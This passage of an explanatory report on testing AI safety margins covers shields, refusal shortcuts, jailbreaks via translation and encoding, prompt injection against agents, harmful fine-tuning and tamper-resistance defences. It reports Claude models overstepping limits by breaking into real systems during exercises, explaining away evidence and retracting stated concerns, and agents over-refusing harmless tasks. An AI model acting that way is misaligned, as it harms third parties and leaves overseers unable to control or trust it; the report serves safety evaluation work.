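| Pedestrians, no filter | On | 0% | 0% |
| Pedestrians and filter | Off | 44% | 60% |
| Pedestrians and filter | On | 0% | 0% |

Shifting the pedestrians quadrupled the collision rate of the policy that had learned to avoid them without the filter. With the filter on, the shift made no difference, although the true collision rate could still be as high as 1.5% after 200 runs without a collision. When the filter was off, the policy that had trained with it again did much worse than the policy that had trained without it.

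Ferlez and colleagues also tested the filtered car on a different track, where it hit nobody and completed 97% to 98% of the route. However, they first trained the policies for another 500 runs on that track, so the result provides little evidence about how well a policy copes with an unfamiliar track.

### Where a shield's margin ends

Both shields did well because their models stayed accurate during the tests. The pole obeyed the same physics at step 900 as at step 100, and the steering filter measured the distance and direction to each pedestrian wherever the pedestrian stood. A harder test would break one of the assumptions built into a shield's model.

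The car from the earlier examples needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so its shield starts braking 25 metres from the pedestrian. If a wet road halves the braking force, the car hits the pedestrian at about 14 metres per second. Starting 5 metres earlier would compensate for losing a sixth of the braking force, but not for losing half. The margin is therefore best stated as the largest error in the shield's model that the shield can tolerate.

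The driving tests showed small signs of this. The filter used a simplified model of the car, and Ferlez and colleagues attribute the few remaining collisions to the difference between that model and the simulated car. Other methods learn a function that is used to prove a controller stable. Kushwaha and Biron list whether such proofs remain valid under distribution shift as an open problem.

A shield can also push the system into a danger the shield wasn't designed to prevent. The steering filter accounted for pedestrians but not kerbs. By the end of training, the car with the filter hit the kerb in 30% of runs, compared with 8% for the car that had trained among pedestrians without the filter.

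### Refusals that depend on surface cues

Refusal training may teach a model to respond to features that merely accompanied harm in the training data, rather than to recognise harm itself. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, found two such shortcuts in reasoning models. One is the chat template, the fixed markers that software puts around a user's message. The other is alarming vocabulary, such as "exploit", which also appears in harmless questions about computer security.

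The model's shortcuts changed during reinforcement learning. In the first 40 steps, it came to rely on the template. Over the next 60, it relied on the template less but refused more and more harmless requests, apparently because of their vocabulary. By then it was receiving almost the full reward, so further training could do little to teach it to distinguish alarming words from harmful purposes.

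As a remedy, they find the words that most affect a refusal and write harmless requests containing them, which the model must answer. They also train the model to give the same safe answer when it cannot see the template. The table compares this with ordinary reinforcement learning. The first two result columns are averages over three sets of harmful requests, and the last covers harmless requests that look harmful.

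| Model and training | Harmful requests resisted, with template | Without template | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, ordinary | 99.9% | 93.4% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, remedy | 97.1% | 93.4% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, ordinary | 99.5% | 87.9% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, remedy | 95.0% | 91.3% | 20% |
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary | 99.6% | 86.1% | 34% |
| Qwen3 4B, remedy | 98.3% | 92.9% | 19% |

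With the template, ordinary training looks nearly perfect, but removing it raises Qwen's failure rate on the same requests from under 1% to 14%. Liu and colleagues judge their method mainly by how much it narrows this gap, which can mislead. On the 7B model, the gap shrank only because the model became less safe with the template. The other two models did become safer without the template. The clearest benefit was that all three models refused far fewer harmless requests.

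A separate model that checks replies for harm can have the same weakness. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that such guard models widely treat refusal wording as a sign that a reply is harmless, and links this to an imbalance in their training data. A harmful reply that opens with an apology might therefore get past both the model's own training and the guard.

### Other languages and agents with tools

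A harmful request is just as harmful when translated into another language. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79% of them when an attacker could try several of these languages, but to only about 1% in English. GPT-4 is an old model and current ones may do much better, but the result shows that testing a model in English is no substitute for testing it in other languages.

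Agents that use tools read web pages, files and messages that other people wrote, and an attacker can hide instructions in any of them. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examined models trained to resist attacks on agents and found that they, too, relied on trigger words. Attacks that encoded their text to hide those words got past the models' defences 81% to 86% of the time, and attacks phrased as ordinary requests did so 73% to 78% of the time.

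The same training damaged the agents' ordinary work. They refused when harmless content contained a trigger word, and one refusal could keep an agent from finishing its task. Between 36% and 99% of tasks timed out, compared with 13% to 50% for models without the training. A wrong refusal can do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot, because the agent may lose all its work so far rather than a single reply.

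### When the system misjudges its situation

A system that has learned a boundary correctly can still cross it if it misjudges its situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four such cases, in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during security exercises. The instructions described a fictional target and ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

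Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, after searching 141,006 test runs. It initially attributed them to the models' belief that the targets were part of the exercise. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too simple, because the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Anthropic later showed the evidence from this run, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs that its environment was real in only about 1% of its steps, and had described what it saw as part of a simulation in 72%.

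Anthropic then replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence or instructions, to see what would have stopped the models.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | Mentioned that it might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but went outside the exercise about as often (45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target was on the public internet | Never continued the original plan, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
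| Internal research model | Its reasoning began by stating that the target was real | Backed off in 100% of replays instead of 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | Further proof that the company was real | Acted against it in 67% of replays instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was forbidden | Acted against it in 23% of replays, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction from the operator forbidding access | Never acted against it |

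The research model's actions seem to have depended on whether it believed the target was real. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, but assumed it had permission. Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain, because hints that the target was real changed what it wrote much more than what it did. When it wrote that there was some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retracted the statement in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%.

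When a safety boundary depends on what a system believes, its margin is the amount of evidence needed to make the system stop. Suppose a system stops once it thinks its target is more likely real than simulated, and starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation. If it treats each new sign as three times as likely in the real world as in a simulation, it stops after five signs. If it treats each sign as only 1.2 times as likely, it stops after 26. If it explains every sign away, it never stops. The rule would be dangerous even if the system reasoned perfectly, because it allows an attack when there is a 49% chance that the victim is real.

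If the rule "do not attack real systems" is replaced with "use only the systems you have permission to use", the model no longer has to determine which systems are real. It can still be wrong about what it has permission to do. Opus 4.7 claimed to have permission in 75% of its answers, but when Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model answered every time that its actions were not permitted. Permission is easier to check than whether the world is a simulation, because the instructions give a definite answer.

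Reminders of the rule also lost much of their effect within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a message limiting it to the named systems came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the message came three turns earlier. The runs themselves lasted for hours and included up to about 2,000 actions.

These incidents can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the models had been told to break into something and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. It is also unclear whether any model secretly knew the truth. Measurements of the models' internal states hinted at unspoken doubts, but Anthropic considers this evidence weak. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had given it internet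 access on purpose, so such behaviour does not require a mistaken connection.

Newer models did better, but still poorly. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after concluding, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The test therefore cannot show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one.

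Training can probably reduce the problem. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a version that had received more training on appropriate limits, including impossible tasks where only accepting failure was rewarded. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, that version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning and Mythos 5 averaged 4.1.

### A test plan

1. Change the world one feature at a time. Run the task five times as long as in training, move the obstacles and weaken the brakes. Exceeding the agreed failure rate counts as failing the test, however well the system performs the task. If the system has a shield, include changes that make the shield's model wrong.
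2. Change the form of requests but not their meaning. Take harmful requests that the model refuses and remove the template, translate them, encode them or place them in a file that an agent will read. A clear rise in harmful replies is a failure, because the harm has stayed the same. Then put alarming words into harmless requests. Here, a clear rise in refusals or unfinished tasks is the failure.
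3. Change what the system is likely to believe. Offer the same forbidden action in settings that look real, simulated and ambiguous, and make some tasks impossible by permitted means. Taking the action in any of these settings is a failure, because the system may one day mistake a real setting for a simulated one. State the rule once at the start and repeat the test after hundreds of steps.
4. Give the system a permitted way to stop, and test with and without it. When Anthropic added one to the research model's instructions, the model gave up within four turns of losing its original target in every replay. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its impossible task eight times, but the command did not work, and it went on to break into a real system.

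An outside filter is the better choice when it can measure the forbidden condition directly, such as the distance to a pedestrian or the address of a computer, and even one failure would be unacceptable. Cutting off internet access works regardless of the model's beliefs, and Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off as intended.

A filter that has to interpret the system's behaviour needs the same tests as the system, and it should not rely on the system's own account of that behaviour. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

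## Testing the margin under further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can use up the weight margin that safety training left. Testers should look for different things depending on who does the fine-tuning. A hospital that trains a chatbot on its own letters wants the model to stay safe, and it can test the result and repair it. Someone who wants to remove the safeguards will keep training until they are gone. Deliberate removal matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and train them, and the developer cannot see that training or take the model back.

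### How quickly safety training comes off

The table shows the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, during fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples intended to remove its safety training.

| Training steps | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

Safety training had mainly changed the first few words of the model's replies, and fine-tuning reversed that change. The training loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it is 6.9 for a probability of 0.1% and 0.7 for 50%. The safety-trained model gave refusals a high probability, so the opening words of the harmful answers had a much higher loss than the words after them. These opening words also produced much larger gradients, and after a few steps the model's predictions had changed most at those positions.

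Harmless training data can do similar damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary instructions: the developer's release, one with extra training on 256 refusals, and one with extra training on about 10,000. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The table gives harmfulness rates.

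| Version | Before | 100 examples, full | 5,000 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's release | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| About 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples took only 25 steps. But the figures for full fine-tuning probably overstate the danger of careful adaptation. After 5,000 examples, the released model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 69% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the model was no longer useful. With LoRA, the score stayed at 65%, but the harmfulness rate still reached 45%.

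Bach and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 3,000 examples from Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, with smaller steps and fewer passes over the data. The attack success rate rose only from 3.2% to 9.8%. When Guo and colleagues ran their experiments, 100 Dolly examples were enough to raise the harmfulness rate to 67%. The two teams used different test requests, but a gap this large suggests that the number of examples is a poor way to measure the margin. A tester should also report the step size and how much general ability the model lost.

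### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain the fragility of safety training by *elasticity*, a tendency of models to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They compare a model to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a soft spring more than a stiff one, and in a model the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness. For a small amount of new training data, their theorem gives

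loss of fit to an earlier dataset ∝ 1 / size of that dataset

If the pretraining text is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the new data weaken the model's fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text.

The theorem assumes that the model learns from all the datasets together and that they all follow a Pareto distribution. In practice, developers train on pretraining text, safety data and new data in turn, which tends to give the latest data more influence. The theorem therefore describes fine-tuning only loosely, and the case for elasticity depends mainly on experiments.

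Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer before the unsafe training but less safe after it. Their safety fell quickly at first and then levelled off, which fits a pull towards pretrained behaviour that weakens as the model gets closer to it. A test with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. The early fall was steeper in larger models, across a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

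Another possible reason for the result is that the safe and unsafe answers came from the same dataset. The model therefore also learned the format of the questions from the safe answers, which may have made the later unsafe training more effective.

### Damage that speeds up

Fine-tuning on a harmless task often moves a model's weights in the few directions that matter for safety, even though a random change to billions of weights would hardly move them in any particular direction. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. The gradient of the new task changes as the weights move, so training that starts out parallel to the dangerous region can curve towards it, like a car that starts parallel to a cliff edge with its steering wheel slightly turned.

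A steady turn produces a sideways movement that grows with the square of time, and the damage to safety grows with the square of that movement. Leaving out smaller terms, the theory gives

movement into sensitive directions ≥ ½ × γ × t² − ε × t

damage ≥ ½ × movement²

Here t is the training time, γ measures how strongly the curvature pushes the weights into the sensitive directions, and ε is an upper limit on how far the first update points in those directions. If ε is zero, the damage is at least γ² × t⁴ / 8, so doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16. If ε is above zero, the bound doesn't guarantee any damage until t exceeds 2ε/γ.

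The result depends on several assumptions:

- Before fine-tuning, the model behaves exactly as its safety training intended. The team also gives a version with weaker conditions.
- Only a few directions in the space of weights matter much for safety.
- The first update is almost at right angles to all of them.
- The curvature steers training towards them with at least the strength γ.
- Training moves smoothly in very small steps, and the bound covers only an early period of unspecified length.

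If the first update has a substantial component along the sensitive directions, as it probably does with harmful data, the damage grows with the square of the fine-tuning time.

The experiments tested only parts of this theory. Springer and colleagues confirmed that safety depends on a few directions much more than on the rest. They also found that, with full fine-tuning, the overlap between a weight change and these directions was mostly larger for risky datasets than for harmless ones, but with LoRA it did not clearly predict harm. They did not measure γ, which would take too much computing, or how damage grew over time.

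They also report that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but two of their results do not fit this. On a harmfulness scale of 1 to 5, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either mathematics problems or conversation summaries. The theory describes what happens when its conditions hold, and these results suggest that the conditions do not always hold.

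### Harm recognised but not refused

Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but that this recognition no longer triggers a refusal. They call the link between recognition and refusal *routing*.

To look for the lost link, they read the hidden states of each layer as if that layer were about to choose the first word of the reply. In the safety-trained model, words that begin a refusal gained strength through the later layers and ended up strongest. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, these words still gained strength, but words that begin a compliant answer gained strength earlier and ended up stronger.

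The team then ran both models on the same request and replaced the damaged model's final-layer output with the undamaged model's. This restored 97% of the original lead of refusal words over compliant ones. A high figure is expected here, because the final layer's output almost completely determines the next word. Replacing the output of earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it places most of the damage late in the network.

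Recovery also took few examples. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the harmfulness rate back to 0%, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. Starting the reply with a refusal phrase cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000. But this is weak evidence that anything from safety training survived, because a refusal phrase also reduces harmfulness in base models that never had safety training.

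### Testing the explanations against each other

Elasticity predicts that a model with more safety training will lose more of its safety under further fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found the opposite when they compared their two extra-trained versions. In all six comparisons with full fine-tuning, across two models and two sets of harmless instructions, the version with about 10,000 extra refusals ended up less harmful. Elasticity may still describe what happens when someone deliberately removes safety training, since Ji and colleagues used unsafe answers where Guo and colleagues used harmless ones.

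The quick recovery is a bigger difficulty for Ji and colleagues, who also hold that training a model away from its pretrained behaviour is harder than letting it return. Ten examples restored the refusals that 100 examples had removed. The comparison is not quite even, because the ten examples taught refusal directly and the 100 were unrelated to refusal.

Bach and colleagues offer partial support for elasticity. They fine-tuned models on either the 20% of Dolly examples that produced the largest gradients or the 20% whose gradients were closest to the median. The large-gradient examples left the model's word probabilities closer to those of the pretrained model and further from those of the safety-trained one. In the last layer, their gradients also pointed slightly more towards the pretrained weights, but the correlations were modest (0.18 to 0.41), and the middle layers did not show this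 effect. A model that had merely stopped refusing would also resemble its pretrained version more closely, so the result fits the routing account too.

The historical figures for Llama-2 do not show whether damage grows with the fourth power of time. Its harmfulness rate had risen by 20.9 percentage points after two steps and by 74.9 after four. That is 3.6 times as much, close to the factor of four that the curvature theory predicts for harmful data. But a rate cannot exceed 100%, and the theory's measure of damage is log probability. A proper test would be to record the log probability of refusals after every step of harmless fine-tuning, which takes little compute.

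The curvature theory is also in some tension with Guo and colleagues' measurements of sharpness, which is how strongly a small change to the weights affects the probability of a refusal. Safety training had made most layers about 100 times less sharp. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then made the last layer 11 times sharper for refusals, but only 1.2 times sharper for science questions. The theory's main calculation, however, uses the model's sharpness before fine-tuning and treats later changes as minor corrections.

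The rise in sharpness may be a symptom of weakening refusal rather than its cause. When a model is almost certain to refuse, the gradient of the refusal is close to zero, so the measured sharpness is low. Sharpness rises as the refusal becomes less certain, whatever the reason.

The routing account fits the quick recovery best of the three. It is compatible with the curvature theory, because that theory describes how training reaches the sensitive weights and the routing account describes what the model stops doing once those weights have changed.

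### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Springer and colleagues trained two small models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, then gave them 520 harmful requests on other subjects. The table shows how harmful their responses were after full fine-tuning, from 1 (harmless) to 5.

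| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning the Llama model on bad advice did far more damage than fine-tuning it on mathematics. In the Qwen model, mathematics did almost as much damage, so most of the harm there may have come from fine-tuning in general. Springer and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to overlap with the directions that matter for safety. Other researchers have traced it to a shift, identified in the model's hidden states, in the "persona" the model adopts. Both explanations may describe the same change.

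### Limiting change during fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose can limit the loss of safety by choosing their data carefully. Bach and colleagues recommend training on examples with medium-sized gradients. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the attack success rate from 3.2% to 4.9%, while random examples raised it to 9.8% and those with the largest gradients raised it to 15.1%. The large-gradient examples were often tasks with very short answers, which conflict with the model's wordy style. Leaving those examples out worked better than limiting the size of each gradient.

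Guo and colleagues had less success with another selection rule, which keeps the examples whose gradients conflict least with safety. In the version with 256 extra refusals, this rule lowered the harmfulness rate from 83% to 54% with one measure of conflict and to 62% with another. In the version with about 10,000 extra refusals, using the second measure raised the rate from 63% to 71%. Selecting data can reduce the damage, but the tester still has to measure safety afterwards and may need a few dozen safety examples to restore it.

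A company that offers fine-tuning as a service also controls the training algorithm, so it can protect the first words of the reply directly. One method weakens the push on a word as the word becomes likelier than it was in the original model:

strength of the push = 2 × σ(−β × log(new probability / original probability))

Here σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and a larger β makes the push fade sooner. β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for every token after that. By the time a token is ten times as likely as before, the push has fallen to 2% of its normal strength with a β of 2, but only to 89% with a β of 0.1.

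| Training data for Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmfulness rate, ordinary training | With the limit | Task score, ordinary training | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The limit reduced performance only a little on summaries and by about four points on mathematics, where ordinary training had done little harm anyway. It offers no protection once the weights are public, because anyone who trains the model on their own computer can leave the limit out.

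### Simulating an attack during training

For open-weight models, the developer has to build the protection into the weights before release. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance), which rehearses harmful fine-tuning during safety training:

1. The algorithm takes the current model and simulates several steps of a harmful fine-tuning attack on it.
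2. It measures how strongly the attacked model still prefers refusals to harmful answers.
3. It changes the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would leave this preference stronger.
4. A second loss keeps the model's predictions and hidden states on ordinary text close to what they were.

Ordinary safety training improves only the model's current behaviour. TAR tries to widen the margin directly by searching for safe weights whose nearby weights are also safe. Its developers describe it as the first method to withstand their tests.

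TAR's main weakness is that its simulated attacks are short and come from a chosen set, while a real attack can last longer or use other settings. TAR also needs many training steps for each update. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparison because the method takes a lot of computation and is delicate. The paper cites two earlier studies by other teams in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable.

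### Making harmful fine-tuning damage the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) takes a different approach, called SEAM. Harmful fine-tuning normally leaves a model's general ability intact. SEAM sets the weights so that learning harmful answers also destroys that ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

The method compares two gradients, one from harmful answers and one from ordinary ones. Training makes them point in opposite directions as far as possible. A small step that lowers the loss on harmful answers then changes the loss on ordinary text by about

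−(length of the step) × (cosine of the angle between the gradients) × (length of the ordinary gradient)

Suppose the step has length 0.01 and the ordinary gradient has length 2. If the cosine is 0.5, the step also lowers the ordinary loss by 0.01, so harmful training does no damage. If the cosine is −0.5, the step raises the ordinary loss by 0.01, and the damage adds up over many steps. A second part of the method makes harmful answers less likely at the start, so an attacker needs more of these steps. A third part trains the model to refuse.

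Before any attack, a Llama-2-7B model trained with SEAM did almost as well as the original model on general tests and learned harmless new tasks about equally well. Wang and colleagues then attacked it with kinds of harm that SEAM's training had left out. In the table, ability is the average score on four general tests.

| Strength of attack | Original: harmfulness | Original: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
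|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| Weakest | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| Medium | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Strongest | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0% | 26.6% |

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score is above 10% and its ability above 30%. No attack in their main experiments met both conditions, but the weakest attack in the table narrowly did. An attacker would therefore do better with gentle training than with harsh training, the reverse of the usual situation.

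SEAM still limited harmfulness when attackers mixed harmful examples into ordinary data. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the original model's harmfulness score rose to 76.6%, while the SEAM model's rose to 9.5% and it lost no ability. Wang and colleagues tried a few attacks designed to get around the defence, but left attacks that pursue one harmful task while preserving the model's abilities to later work. They also did not test very large models.

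### What independent tests found

Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. A 2025 review by Stephen Casper and colleagues compared these claims with tests by other teams and concluded that the best defences had been shown to withstand only several hundred steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites this gap as a reason for building a common test.

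TamperBench tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning, harmful fine-tuning and changes to the hidden states. For each combination of model and tampering, a program tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. It rejected any setting that reduced the model's score on a knowledge test by more than a tenth, because a model that complies with every request can still be useless. Without that rule, one model looked very harmful even though its knowledge score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

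The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether replies comply and how specific and convincing they are. In the worst case, all 21 models scored above 0.74. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences, including TAR, circuit breakers and the triplet loss of Simko and colleagues.

TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any tampering, its knowledge score was only 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The triplet loss made almost no difference against deliberate attacks, with a worst-case score of 0.87. It helped somewhat with harmless fine-tuning, lowering the average harm score from 0.35 to 0.26.

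Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. They then tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and adjusted two of the defences to resist it. One of them, Booster, cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, both defences still let the score reach at least 0.82. Such defences may therefore be useful to a fine-tuning service whose screening misses a few harmful examples in customers' data, but they do not make it safe to publish the weights.

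In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. After harmful fine-tuning, a Llama-3 model with 70 billion parameters had a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The benchmark's results on elasticity were mixed. After tampering, the Qwen3 models that their developer had trained further were mostly less harmful than their base versions, while the corresponding Llama models were slightly more harmful, apparently because they wrote better answers.

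The benchmark did not include SEAM, but Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested it and TAR in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They found that simple methods without fine-tuning raised the share of successful harmful requests from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Both defences make harmful fine-tuning harder but leave the model's harmful knowledge in place, so an attacker who can reach that knowledge another way does not need to fine-tune.

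### Removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

A model cannot reveal what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out text about biology that could help someone build a weapon. The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a blocklist. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two such terms and passed at once.
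2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged dangerous.

The classifier used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, about 8% of the pretraining text.

The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. They trained the unfiltered model until it answered half of the questions correctly, where guessing would get a quarter right. The filtered models answered far fewer correctly but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also resisted fine-tuning on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

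Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to restore access to it. With filtering, the attacker has to teach the model the subject, which takes far more data. Still, 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train these models, so a determined group with the right texts might succeed. The figure of 10,000 steps comes from the developers' own experiments, since TamperBench tested only models that rely on refusals.

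Filtering pretraining data would also remove some of the behaviour that elasticity is supposed to pull a model back to. Ji and colleagues suggest cleaning the data for that reason, but consider it too expensive. O'Brien and colleagues' filter is inexpensive, which weakens this objection for new models, but using it on an existing model would mean repeating pretraining.

A filtered model could still use dangerous facts supplied in its prompt, for example by a search tool. Adding circuit breakers helped against this, but no combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the facts in its prompt.

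Filtering also works only for harm that depends on specialised knowledge. A model can learn to write a threatening letter from ordinary text. Even specialised knowledge can survive filtering if the model can work it out from the remaining text, as Li and colleagues found when they filtered texts about drugs they had invented.
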